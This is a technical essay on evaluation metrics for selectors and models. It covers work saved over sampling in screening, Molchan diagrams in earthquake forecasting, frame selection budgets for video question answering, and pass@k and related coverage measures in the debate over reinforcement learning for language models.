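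In *An analysis of work saved over sampling*, Kusa, Lipani and colleagues (2023) rescale WSS from 0 (the worst possible score) to 1 (the best) to make results comparable. They show that the rescaled score equals the true negative rate, the share of irrelevant documents that reviewers skip. In the example, reviewers skip 1,190 of 1,800 irrelevant documents, for a rate of 0.66.

Kusa (2024), in *Automated Eligibility Screening and its Evaluation*, compares seven models on Cohen's 15 topics and reports that averaging WSS ranks them in the wrong order. Only two models changed places, and their average WSS scores were nearly equal, at 0.3351 and 0.3348. The theoretical argument is stronger. The share of relevant documents ranged from 0.5% to 27% across topics, so the highest possible WSS ranged from about 0.95 down to 0.69.

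The true negative rate is better for comparing classifiers across topics, but it doesn't show how much work they save. If 90% of the documents are relevant, a perfect classifier has a true negative rate of 100% but saves only 10% of the reading.

Both measures can vary a lot by chance because they depend on where the classifier ranks the document that brings recall to 95%. A single relevant document near the bottom of the list can erase most of the work saved. *Evaluation design conditions the expert-vs-auto MeSH gap* (2026) reran the same command seven times on one topic and found differences of up to 0.144 in WSS@95 on the same part of the data. Another model's scores differed by up to 0.26 when the random starting state changed. A single run is therefore weak evidence that one classifier saves more work than another.

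WSS also assumes that reviewers know when they have found 95% of the relevant documents, but they would have to read everything to be sure. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) tests a method that picks about 20% of its documents at random, partly so that reviewers can estimate how many relevant ones remain. Its average WSS@95 was 63%, compared with 74% for AutoTAR, which doesn't include this sampling. Ranking the two on WSS alone would penalize the first method for work that helps reviewers decide when to stop.

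### The Molchan diagram

Earthquake forecasters face a similar problem. A forecaster who declares a permanent alarm everywhere will never miss an earthquake, but the forecast is useless. Molchan (2008), in *Space-Time Earthquake Prediction*, analyzes a diagram that plots two errors against each other:

- n, the share of earthquakes that the alarms miss
- τ, the share of time and space under alarm

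Never raising an alarm gives n = 1 and τ = 0, and a permanent alarm gives n = 0 and τ = 1. Random alarms fall on the diagonal between these points, where n + τ = 1. A forecast with skill falls below the diagonal by a vertical distance of 1 − n − τ.

The result depends on how the forecaster measures space. Suppose 90% of earthquakes occur in one half of a region, and a forecaster keeps that half under permanent alarm. If the forecaster measures space by area, τ is 0.5 and n is 0.1, so the score is 0.4, even though the forecaster has predicted nothing about when earthquakes will happen. If the forecaster instead weights each area by its usual number of earthquakes, τ is 0.9 and the score is zero.

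Molchan proves that only this second weighting puts all strategies equivalent to random guessing on the diagonal. The same correction can help with recordings. If games usually become tense in their final minute, an evaluator can weight each minute in proportion to how often events occur in it, so that a selector that always takes the final minute gets no credit for skill.

With few events, a forecast can also score well by luck. *A paradigm for developing earthquake probability forecasts based on geoelectric data* (2019) tests for this with the binomial distribution. If alarms cover 30% of the time and space and ten earthquakes occur, random alarms catch three on average. They catch five or more about 15% of the time, so five hits, which give a score of 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, are weak evidence of skill. A forecast needs six hits for the probability of doing as well by chance to fall below 5%.

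### The formula behind both measures

WSS and the Molchan score are the same quantity in different notation. In screening, the share left unread is 1 − q and the share of relevant documents missed is 1 − R. In forecasting, n is 1 − R and τ is q. Therefore

- WSS = (1 − q) − (1 − R) = R − q
- Molchan score = 1 − (1 − R) − q = R − q

Selecting everything gives R = 1 and q = 1, so R − q is zero. A random selection has an expected recall of q, so its expected score is also zero, whatever its size.

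The formula can also be written in terms of the false positive rate F, the share of quiet material that the selector picks. The selection consists of event material and quiet material, so

q = πR + (1 − π)F

Subtracting this from R gives

R − q = (1 − π)(R − F)

R − F is the informedness from the section on chance levels. R − q therefore equals informedness multiplied by 1 − π, the share of the material that is quiet. Its maximum is 1 − π, because a selector that misses no events can skip only the quiet material.

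The table compares five selections from the 100-second recording, in which events fill 70 seconds. The last column is the distance between each selection's TE and the ground truth's TE of 0.30, as in ΔTE.

| Selection | F1 | Recall | TE | R − q | Distance from ground-truth TE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful: 70 seconds, 59.5 right | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 49 seconds, all right | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
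| Everything | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Random 70 seconds (average) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 seconds, 5 right | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.90 | −0.03 | 0.60 |

The careful selector scores only slightly higher on F1 than selecting everything (0.85 against 0.824), but its R − q is 0.15, while selecting everything scores zero. The maximum R − q on this recording is 0.30, so the careful selector reaches half of it.

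The other two efficiency measures can mislead on their own. TE is highest for the ten-second selection, which misses 93% of the event time. The distance from the ground-truth TE is zero for both the careful selector and the random one. R − q distinguishes these two selectors but, like informedness, doesn't show how much work remains, so a report that includes it should still state the selected share.

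### Reporting a pair of numbers or one score

Evaluators can report recall and the selected share separately or combine them into one score. With separate numbers, readers can see what they would gain and lose, but they often can't rank the selectors. In the table, the careful selector finds more than the 49-second one but saves less, so neither is better on both counts.

A combined score always produces a ranking because it contains an exchange rate between missed events and extra work. Stating the costs makes that rate visible. Suppose that reviewing a second costs 1 and missing a second of an event costs c. The total cost of a selection is

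cost = seconds reviewed + c × event seconds missed

The careful selector costs 70 + 10.5c, the 49-second selector costs 49 + 21c, and selecting everything costs 100. Selecting nothing costs 70c. The best choice depends on c:

| Cost of missing one event second (c) | Cheapest selection |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | Nothing |
| 1 to 2 | 49 seconds, all right |
| 2 to 2.86 | Careful selector |
| Above 2.86 | Everything |

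R − q fixes the exchange rate c at 1/π. On this recording c is 1.43, which is why R − q ranks the 49-second selector first. On a recording where events fill 1% of the time, c would be 100. A developer who uses R − q on both recordings therefore assumes, perhaps without realizing it, that a missed second matters 70 times as much in the sparser recording.

*Integrating b-Value and Background Seismicity Rate for Spatial Earthquake Forecasting* (2026) sets its alarm threshold where R − q is highest and calls this the optimal balance between detection and alarm cost. By Molchan's analysis, this threshold is optimal only if a permanent alarm everywhere would cost as much as missing every earthquake. If those two costs differ, the optimal strategy is to raise an alarm wherever the expected cost of missing an earthquake exceeds the cost of the alarm.

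Fβ contains an exchange rate too, but it leaves out part of the work. Written in counts, it is

Fβ = (1 + β²)TP / ((1 + β²)TP + β²FN + FP)

The Fβ score penalizes a missed second β² times as much as a wrongly picked one. It doesn't penalize a correctly picked second at any β, although somebody still has to review it. On the example recording, correct seconds make up 85% of the careful selector's review time.

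Kusa describes a combined score called utility, which does charge for all the material reviewed:

Utility = (β × recall + 1 − burden) / (β + 1)

With β = 1, utility is 0.5 + (R − q)/2, so it ranks selectors as R − q does. A higher β gives more weight to recall, and once β is above 2, selecting everything scores higher than the careful selector on the example recording. Selecting everything always scores β/(β + 1), which is 0.9 when β = 9, and readers who don't know this could mistake that score for an excellent result.

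Ratios cause a different problem, because they favor very small selections. Earthquake researchers use the probability gain, R/q, which is 1 for a random alarm. *ANADEF* (2026) warns that the gain can become extremely large when the alarm covers very little area and there are few earthquakes. An alarm that covers 0.1% of a region and happens to catch one of 20 earthquakes has a gain of 50 and an R − q of about 0.05. An alarm that covers 20% of the region and catches 18 of the 20 has a much higher R − q, 0.70, but a gain of only 4.5.

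*Gleaner* (Yang, Fang et al., 2026) uses a similar ratio for software monitoring. Large online services record a trace of how they handled each user request, but they produce too many traces to keep them all. The benefit-cost ratio is the number of distinct patterns among the traces a sampler keeps, divided by the number of traces it keeps. Each sampler in the table had a target of keeping 5% of traces. The last column is the ratio multiplied by the share of traces kept.

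| Sampler | Share kept | Benefit-cost ratio | Patterns found per 100 original traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gleaner | 5.0% | 0.81 | 4.1 |
| TracePicker | 5.0% | 0.76 | 3.8 |
| TraStrainer | 11.2% | 0.43 | 4.8 |
| Random | 5.0% | 0.41 | 2.1 |
| Sieve | 33.2% | 0.33 | 11.0 |
| Sifter | 94.3% | 0.21 | 19.8 |

Sifter kept nearly everything despite its 5% target, so it correctly gets a low ratio. But random sampling has a higher ratio than Sieve, even though Sieve found about five times as many patterns. New patterns become harder to find as the sample grows, so larger samples tend to have lower ratios. A sampler that kept a single trace would get a perfect ratio of 1. The ratio is most useful for comparing samplers that keep the same amount, such as Gleaner, TracePicker and Random.

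For most evaluations, recall and the selected share should be the main results, with the prevalence beside them. If the evaluators know the costs of misses and reviews, they can add the total cost, and if they don't, they can show how the ranking changes with c, as in the table above. A paper that prefers F1 can report it with q and π, because readers can then recover the recall for each recording:

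R = F1 × (q + π) / (2π)

This does not work reliably with averages over many recordings, so the evaluators should publish results for each one.

### Objections to a separate efficiency number

Precision already penalizes a selector for picking too much, but the penalty is weak when events are common, as the first section showed. It is strong when events are rare, because almost any excess material is then quiet. Readers can calculate the selected share if a paper reports precision, recall and prevalence separately, but not if it reports only F1.

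For rare events, precision is also a necessary check on R − q. The selector from the section on chance levels, which selected 90% of the event time and 5% of the quiet time, has an R − q of 0.84 when π = 0.01. It selects only 6% of the recording, but 85% of that is quiet time, which matters to someone who has to respond to every alarm.

Another objection is that missing an event may be far worse than reviewing extra material, so efficiency shouldn't count for much. *The semi-automation of title and abstract screening* reports simulations in which a screening tool replaced a reviewer. The tool saved 99% of the work on a review of antipsychotic drugs but missed 28% of the studies in the final report. On a review of concussion, it saved 93% and missed none. The savings look similar, but missing 28% of the studies would probably be unacceptable.

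When misses have serious consequences, that is a reason to report coverage prominently and set a minimum recall. The amount of work still matters, because a selector is worth using only if it saves work at that recall. Where to set the minimum is harder to settle. *Successful incorporation of single reviewer assessments during systematic review screening* notes that researchers have not agreed on how much loss is acceptable. Its method found 66 of 68 eligible studies in the perinatal review, and whether that is good enough depends on what the other two reported.

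Evaluators can't answer that question with recall because it counts all missed studies equally. *Outcome-based Evaluation of Systematic Review Automation* (2023) therefore proposes comparing the review's conclusions with and without the missed studies. Missing a small study that agrees with the others might change nothing, while missing a large one could reverse the result. This approach measures harm more directly, but it requires enough data to repeat the analysis.

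The most serious objection to efficiency measures is that developers can game them too, most easily by adding quiet material to the total. The 900 extra quiet seconds from the first section would raise the careful selector's R − q from 0.15 to 0.78 and also raise its TE, but the user would still have to review the same 70 seconds. SFR has the same weakness, since recording a video at 60 frames per second instead of 30 halves the ratio if the selector scores the same number of frames.

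Developers can also replace work the measure counts with work it doesn't, for example by having people label more training documents or by using a larger network on fewer frames. Evaluators can prevent much of this by deciding before the test where each recording starts and ends and which work counts. They should also report absolute amounts, such as seconds reviewed, documents labeled and GPU hours, because adding quiet material to a recording doesn't reduce these amounts.

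## Comparing methods at the same budget

When one selector finds more events and another saves more work, recall and the selected share don't show which is better. If both get the same budget, the one that finds more events is better, at least at that budget. F1, informedness, kappa and MCC then also rank the selectors in that order on a given recording, as the section on chance levels showed.

### Setting up the comparison

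Evaluators first have to choose a unit that means the same for every method. Video researchers usually count frames, but some methods fit more into a frame than others. *ProbFaS* (Zhang, Nautiyal and colleagues, 2026) compares its frame selector with uniform sampling and fourteen other selectors. One of these, LENS, tiles up to four neighboring frames into one image, so 32 images can show 128 moments. Q-Frame passes 44 reduced frames that take up about as many tokens as 8 full ones, so the paper compares it at a matching token count. Counting clips can be just as misleading, as PREFAB's baselines showed.

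The frame cap can be a fixed number or a rate. A fixed cap of 64 frames allows eight frames a second in an 8-second clip but only one every 56 seconds in an hour-long film. A rate allows both the same number of frames per second but gives the film far more frames in total.

Some methods use less than the cap allows. In *Shot-Aware Frame Sampling for Video Understanding*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) allowed each method half a frame per second, or 87,286 frames over the whole test. In one setting, the AKS method used only 66,264. Evaluators should report how much of the budget each method used, because a low score may partly reflect unused budget. Some published comparisons don't match budgets, as a later section shows for VideoXum.

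Ties affect precision when only some of the moments with the same score fit under the cap. Suppose the cap is 30 seconds, and a selector scores 20 seconds at 0.9 and another 40 at 0.8, so only ten of the tied seconds fit. If 18 of the top 20 seconds and 24 of the tied 40 lie inside events, precision can be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.93, depending on which ten the code takes. Taking the earliest ten would favor the start of the recording. Choosing them at random gives 18 + 10 × 24/40 = 24 correct seconds on average, for a precision of 0.80.

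Uniform and random selection should use the same budget cap, unit and rounding rules as the other methods. Evaluators should repeat the comparison at several budgets, such as 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 frames, and plot every method's score against the budget. If they know which budget users will have, they should state it before seeing the results.

### How often uniform spacing hits an event

Uniform sampling is often a strong baseline, and a short calculation shows when. Suppose the sample points are s seconds apart and the first falls at a random time between 0 and s. Whenever an event starts, the wait until the next sample point is equally likely to be anything from 0 to s. The sample hits the event if the wait is no longer than the event's length, L. The chance of a hit is therefore

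P(hit) = min(1, L/s)

Random points do worse at the same budget because they leave some large gaps. If k random points fall in a recording of length T, the chance that at least one hits the event is 1 − (1 − L/T)^k. For a long recording with one point per s seconds on average, this is close to 1 − e^(−L/s).

The table uses a budget of one point every ten seconds.

| Event length | Uniform hits | Random hits | Most that another selector could add to uniform |
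|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 10% | 10% | 90 points |
| 5 seconds | 50% | 39% | 50 points |
| 10 seconds | 100% | 63% | 0 |
| 20 seconds | 100% | 86% | 0 |

When events last at least as long as the spacing, no selector can beat uniform sampling on event recall. A selector that concentrates on promising stretches can do worse, because it leaves larger gaps elsewhere. If it moves half its points to one short stretch, the spacing in the rest of the recording doubles to 20 seconds, and a 10-second event there has a 50% chance of being hit.

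When event lengths vary, evaluators should apply the formula to each event and average the results. If half the events last 1 second and half last 19, uniform sampling hits 10% of the short events and all the long ones, or 55% overall. Applying the formula to the average length of 10 seconds would give 100%.

One sample point within an event may not be enough to count repeated movements or tell which way something moved. An event is certain to contain n sample points only if it lasts at least n × s seconds.

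### Event recall at one frame every ten seconds

Zhao and colleagues compared selectors at this budget of 0.1 frames per second on UCF-Crime and XD-Violence, two collections of videos with marked events. Their method, InfoShot, divides a video into shots and picks two frames from each, one typical and one unusual. VSUMM groups similar frames and picks one from each group, and TransNet picks frames where the shot seems to change. The table shows event recall.

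| Method | UCF-Crime | XD-Violence | All events |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoShot | 69.4% | 63.1% | 63.8% |
| Uniform | 69.4% | 59.5% | 60.6% |
| VSUMM | 66.0% | 57.4% | 58.3% |
| TransNet | 41.0% | 37.2% | 37.6% |

There were 1,382 events, of which InfoShot hit about 881 and uniform sampling about 837. The other two content-based methods did worse than uniform sampling. By the formula, uniform sampling can miss only events shorter than about ten seconds, so at least 39% of the events must have been that short. InfoShot had room to improve on uniform sampling, which missed about 545 events, but it hit only about 44 more in total.

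InfoShot's advantage was much larger on very short events. Zhao and colleagues inserted brief images into 8,000 videos and allowed one frame every two seconds. In one group of 2,000 videos, the images typically lasted 0.21 to 0.29 seconds. Uniform sampling hit 11.2% of them, within the 10% to 15% the formula predicts, while InfoShot hit 98.4%. In another group, the images lasted about 0.1 seconds and uniform sampling hit 10%, twice the predicted 5%. The scoring allows some tolerance around each image, which may explain the difference.

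Across all four groups, InfoShot averaged 84.7% and uniform sampling about 13%. This test suits InfoShot particularly well because InfoShot looks for unusual frames, and the inserted images are unrelated to the rest of the video. On Video-MME, a benchmark of general questions about videos, answers based on either method's frames were 67.0% accurate at one frame every four seconds.

### A budget that leaves little to choose

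Even a benchmark of very short events can favor uniform sampling if the frame budget is large. In *Moment-Video*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 questions about brief events, such as a falling object or a flash on a screen. They gave three models 64 frames per video, chosen by uniform sampling or by versions of AKS and A.I.R., which both look for frames related to the question. AKS also spreads its frames over the video, and A.I.R. repeatedly returns to promising parts.

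The columns for the three models show the share of questions answered correctly. The last column covers 300 questions for which annotators marked every necessary event.

| Method | Qwen3.6-27B | InternVL3.5-30B-A3B | Gemma-4-31B | Events hit, out of 609 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 21.4% | 10.4% | 24.0% | 582 |
| AKS | 21.2% | 10.3% | 24.9% | 567 |
| A.I.R. | 20.5% | 9.7% | 25.0% | 559–562 |

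The methods differ in accuracy by at most one percentage point, and each score has a standard error of about 1 to 1.4 points, so the differences are weak evidence that any method is more accurate than the others. However, uniform sampling covered more events than either alternative.

The formula explains why uniform sampling covered so much. The median video lasted only 8 seconds, so 64 frames were about 0.13 seconds apart, while the median event lasted 0.54 seconds. Uniform sampling is certain to hit an event of that length in any video shorter than about 35 seconds, and 79% of the videos were under 20 seconds. It missed only 27 events, which left the other methods little to gain.

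A tighter cap on frames would have tested frame selection better. With 8 frames in an 8-second video, uniform sampling would hit an event of median length only 54% of the time. Selection would also be more useful in longer videos, because 64 uniformly sampled frames in a three-minute video would hit such an event about 19% of the time. But only 41 of the 1,000 videos lasted more than a minute.

### What a single budget hides

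Zhang and colleagues tested all methods with the same answering model, and their results show how much a ranking can change with the budget. The table gives the accuracy of five of the methods on Video-MME, in percent.

| Method | 8 frames | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProbFaS | 63.9 | 65.7 | 67.9 | 69.1 | 70.4 |
| LENS | 62.4 | 65.4 | 67.0 | 69.0 | 70.8 |
| A.I.R. | 60.6 | 62.7 | 63.0 | 63.8 | 64.1 |
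| FOCUS | 59.2 | 60.6 | 62.9 | 64.9 | 64.9 |
| Uniform | 56.3 | 60.2 | 64.4 | 67.0 | 69.1 |

A.I.R. scored 4.3 points higher than uniform sampling with 8 frames and 5.0 points lower with 128. The curves for A.I.R. and FOCUS both cross the uniform curve between 16 and 32 frames. Testing with only 8 frames could make either method look like a clear improvement, while testing with only 128 could lead researchers to reject both. The two methods' curves may flatten because the extra frames show much the same moments, or because the methods don't use the whole budget.

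The curves also show how many frames a method saves at a given accuracy. Zhang and colleagues estimate that 32 ProbFaS frames give about the same accuracy as 90 uniform ones on Video-MME. On two other benchmarks, MLVU and LongVideoBench, 32 ProbFaS frames gave higher accuracy than uniform sampling with up to 768 frames.

Selection often helps less as the budget grows, though not always. *KFS-Bench* (Li, Ishida and colleagues, 2025) reports that its method's lead over uniform sampling on LongVideoBench fell from 6.4 points with 32 frames to 4.6 with 64. But *MarKey* (2026) reports gains over uniform sampling of 3.8 and 4.2 points for two models even with 128 frames. In *Reason First, Retrieve What Matters* (2026), the gain on Video-MME was 3.8 points with 128 frames, 3.6 with 256 and 3.5 with one frame per second. That method searches for more frames only when the model's confidence in its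 answer is low, so some of the gain may come from the extra reasoning.

### Whether better coverage leads to better answers

Accuracy measures frame selection only indirectly, because a model can guess correctly without the right frames or fail with them. Li and colleagues therefore marked the scenes needed to answer 2,179 questions from LongVideoBench and Video-MME. They score a selection on three things:

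- precision, the share of selected frames that lie in the relevant scenes
- scene coverage, the share of relevant scenes that receive enough frames, where "enough" is the smaller of an equal share and a share proportional to the scene's length
- balance, the similarity between the actual division of frames among the scenes and the closest division between equal and proportional

The score for a question is the cube root of the product of precision, coverage and balance. Suppose 24 of 32 selected frames fall in two relevant scenes that last 30 and 10 seconds, so precision is 0.75. If the scenes get 18 and 6 frames, coverage and balance are both 1, and the score is 0.91. If they get 22 and 2, the shorter scene has too few frames. Coverage falls to 0.5, balance to 0.97 and the score to 0.71.

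The overall score is the geometric mean of the scores on all questions, with a minimum of 0.01 per question so that one complete miss doesn't reduce the overall score to zero.

This metric needs a fixed budget because it hardly penalizes selecting too many frames. A selector that picks every frame has perfect coverage and balance, so its score is the cube root of the share of the video taken up by relevant scenes. If that share were 5% in every video, the selector would score 0.37. The highest overall score Li and colleagues report for any method is 0.318, with a cap of 64 frames.

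Li and colleagues checked the metric against accuracy by running two existing selectors, with 200 settings each, for eight combinations of benchmark, answering model, frame budget and the model that matches frames to questions. The rank correlation between the metric and accuracy ranged from 0.53 to 0.89. A correlation this strong is enough to narrow down which settings to try, but accuracy still varied noticeably among settings with nearly the highest metric score. The test is also weak evidence about selectors that work very differently from these two.

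The relationship was weaker when Li and colleagues separated questions about one scene from questions about several. On Video-MME questions that needed several scenes, for example, AKS had a higher metric score than uniform sampling (0.322 against 0.301) but lower accuracy (51.1% against 53.3%) with one model and 64 frames.

In a controlled test, one model answered 53.8% of the Video-MME questions correctly when given no frames from the relevant scenes. It answered 73.2% correctly when given frames only from those scenes, with every relevant scene covered. Even perfect selection therefore raised accuracy by only about 19 points, and the model still got more than a quarter of the questions wrong.

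Liu and colleagues found even more errors that frame selection could not explain. Four models received up to eight frames per second, and annotators judged those frames sufficient to answer 278 to 291 of 300 questions, depending on the model. The models answered 21% to 32% of those questions correctly. In a separate test, people who watched the videos answered 84% of a sample of questions correctly. Removing the frames that showed the events lowered the models' accuracy by 8 to 15 points, so coverage still mattered.

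A coverage metric that ignores the task can be a poor guide to performance on it. *STEC* (Lin, 2026) scores frames on visual detail, spread over time and lack of repetition. With 16 frames per video, a selector called Katna scored 0.663 and uniform sampling scored 0.463. But when a system used the frames to find the video that matched a description, its first choice was right 49.9% of the time with Katna and 50.6% with uniform sampling. Lin says the metric is not meant to predict accuracy on such tasks.

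### What equal budgets leave unequal

Capping the number of frames a method selects doesn't limit how many it examines, which is what the sampled-frame ratio from the previous section measures. *FORTE* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sets a separate budget for the frames examined. The answering model always received 64 frames, but the number of frames a selector could score for relevance varied. The table shows the accuracy of a selector called BOLT on two benchmarks.

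| Frames scored | LongVideoBench | Video-MME |
|---|---|---|
| None (uniform sampling) | 62.4% | 67.7% |
| One every 10 seconds (BOLT) | 59.3% | 63.4% |
| One every 2 seconds (BOLT) | 63.9% | 69.4% |

BOLT did worse than uniform sampling with the smaller scoring budget and better with the larger one. This may be partly because, at one candidate frame every ten seconds, a video shorter than about 11 minutes has fewer than 64 candidates. A comparison that fixed only the number of selected frames would not have shown that the result depends on the scoring budget.

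The time spent choosing frames can also exceed the time saved by using fewer. Zhang and colleagues timed the selectors on 90 Video-MME questions. ProbFaS averaged 11.5 seconds per question, and the other methods they timed took from 4 to 139 seconds. Answering took 2.0 seconds with 32 frames and 6.5 seconds with 128. Uniform sampling with 128 frames was therefore about twice as fast as ProbFaS with 32, and more accurate on Video-MME (69.1% against 67.9%). ProbFaS makes more sense when the model can't take more frames, or on benchmarks such as LongVideoBench, where it scored 69.2% with 32 frames and uniform sampling scored 64.9% with 128.

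Tuning can give one method an advantage too. Li and colleagues report their own selector's results at the settings that scored highest on the benchmark itself, chosen separately for each model and frame budget. The two main rival methods kept one setting per benchmark. For one model on LongVideoBench, Li and colleagues give results for ten settings of their method. The best reached 65.5%, 1.9 points above the stronger rival, while the average was 64.9%, 1.3 points above it. Their method beat both rivals at all ten settings, so tuning explains only part of its lead.

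The advantage from tuning grows with the number of settings tried, just as the best result from random sampling improves with more attempts. Evaluators can reduce this advantage by tuning all methods on separate videos with the same number of trials. Huang and colleagues avoided it for their own method by using one set of default values in all their main experiments.

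## Coverage scores for language models and agents

Evaluators often score language models on coverage too. They count the problems a model solves in at least one of several attempts, the expected facts its answer mentions, or the flaws it flags in code. A model can raise each of these scores by producing more output, just as a selector can raise its recall by picking more items.

### Counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds

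Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts gives the right answer. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of solving a problem is

1 − (1 − p)^k

The table shows what a blind guesser would score if it chose every possible answer equally often.

| Possible answers | 1 try | 16 tries | 64 tries | 1,024 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 options | 0.25 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
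| 30 values | 0.03 | 0.42 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Whole numbers from 0 to 999 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.64 |

The last row matters because researchers often test models on AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

Real models don't guess uniformly, so the table is only a rough guide. To estimate how often a particular model would succeed by guessing, an evaluator can score its answers to each problem against the correct answer to a different problem. This is the shuffled ground truth test from the section on chance levels.

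In practice, evaluators run n attempts per problem, count the c correct ones and calculate the chance that k attempts drawn from the n include a correct one:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If one of eight attempts is correct, pass@4 for that problem is 1 − 35/70 = 0.5.

A high pass@k is useful when a check, such as a set of tests for a computer program, can reliably pick out the correct attempt. The user then generates k attempts and keeps the program that works. Without such a check, the user has k answers and no way to know which is right.

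### The dispute over reinforcement learning

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pass@k to compare models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) with the base models they started from. In RLVR, a common way of training models to reason, a model attempts many problems, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

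The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised single-attempt success on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell.

Both results can hold at once. Suppose a base model solves each problem on 10% of attempts, while a trained model solves 60% of the problems on 90% of attempts and never solves the rest. The trained model has the higher pass@1 score (0.54 versus 0.10), but the base model has the higher pass@64 score (above 0.99 versus 0.60).

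Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions the base model could already reach, but narrows the range of problems the model can solve. But a base model that guesses more widely would produce the same crossing curves on problems with few possible answers.

Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those a model solved on fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the base model produced at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model did so for 23 of 25. On AIME, the base model did so for five of six problems, leaving out an ambiguous case, and the trained model for four of six.

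These samples are small, so the coding results are better evidence that guessing isn't the whole explanation. A program that passes every test is almost impossible to produce by luck, and base models overtook trained ones on the coding tasks too.

### Checking the reasoning

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that pass@k gives base models too much credit for right answers with flawed reasoning. They propose CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if the answer is correct and the written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), passes a check by a second language model. On this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model scored higher than its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

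They also offer a theoretical reason why rewarding answers should improve reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning leads to a correct answer with probability α, unsound reasoning does so with a lower probability β, and a share s of attempts is sound. The average reward is sα + (1 − s)β, so sound attempts earn more than average by

(1 − s)(α − β)

With α = 0.9, β = 0.3 and s = 0.2, the average reward is 0.42. Sound attempts earn 0.48 more than average and unsound ones 0.12 less, so training favors the sound ones. The argument applies only when some attempts at a problem succeed and others fail. It doesn't cover problems the model never solves in training, so it can't show that training expands the range of solvable problems.

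Training can also raise a model's accuracy without making its answers depend on its written reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found tasks on which cutting a trained model's reasoning short left its answers essentially unchanged.

CoT-Pass@K also depends on the judge detecting mistakes. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo, 2026) tested this by damaging 720 correct solutions in several ways, including changing one number in the middle of the reasoning while leaving the final answer correct.

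| Judge | Accepted, unedited | Accepted, one number changed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 93% | 93% |
| Qwen3.6 | 98% | 98% |
| R1-distill, the judge Wen and colleagues used | 90% | 92% |

Deleting the last quarter of the reasoning also made little difference. V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 rejected far more solutions when the final answer was wrong, but pass@k already excludes those. R1-distill accepted most of the wrong answers too.

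A judge that mainly checks the answer adds little to pass@k. CoT-Pass@K averaged 19.7 points below pass@k for the older generation of models, which included the base model Wen and colleagues used, but only 4.1 points below it for newer models.

Changing one number introduces only a small error, so the audit doesn't show that judges would accept reasoning that is wrong throughout. The large gap on older models suggests that the judges did reject some of those models' solutions. Still, a high CoT-Pass@K is weak evidence of sound reasoning unless the evaluator has first tested the judge on solutions with deliberately added errors.

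### Requiring a minimum success rate

In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) propose a measure that doesn't need a judge. Cover@τ is the share of problems that a model solves on at least a fraction τ of its attempts. Suppose one model solves every problem half the time, and another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5, but as τ rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the first model's Cover@τ falls from 1 to 0 while the second's stays at 0.5.

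Dragoi and colleagues prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ, with weights

k(1 − τ)^(k − 1)

The total weight below any τ is 1 − (1 − τ)^k. For pass@256, 92% of the weight lies below τ = 0.01, so the score depends mostly on whether a model ever succeeds and very little on how reliably it does.

They applied the measure to a base model and several trained versions of it. The table shows results in percent for an integration task and the average of five mathematics tasks with unfamiliar kinds of problems. The trained versions in the table differ only in their training algorithm.

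| Model | Integration: pass@1 | Integration: Cover@0.8 | Five tasks: Cover@0.2 | Five tasks: Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 49.7 | 39.7 | 14.9 | 1.1 |
| GRPO | 59.7 | 48.7 | 22.7 | 12.0 |
| PPO | 57.9 | 55.7 | 22.7 | 13.7 |
| KL-Cov | 58.6 | 56.3 | 33.6 | 23.3 |

GRPO had the highest pass@1 on integration but fell well behind PPO and KL-Cov when a model had to succeed 80% of the time. The base model almost never reached that level on the five tasks.

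The threshold has to be well above the guessing rate. A blind guesser on four-option questions succeeds 25% of the time, so with enough attempts its Cover@0.2 is close to 1. PA%K has the same weakness when a random detector flags slightly more than K% of the points.

Cover@τ clarifies the dispute but does not fully settle it. On one probability task, the base model solved the most problems when given very many attempts, but its coverage dropped sharply when Dragoi and colleagues counted a problem only if at least 2.5% of attempts succeeded. Such rare successes are valuable to someone who can easily check thousands of attempts but nearly worthless to someone who will read one answer, so whether they count as ability depends on the use.

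*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting pass@k at 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 attempts, because training can raise the success rate with one attempt while lowering it with many. Evaluators should plot the success rate expected from guessing on the same graph.

### Long answers and the TREC length allowance

Many evaluators score a written answer by the share of expected points it mentions. This is recall, so adding material can raise the score but never lower it.

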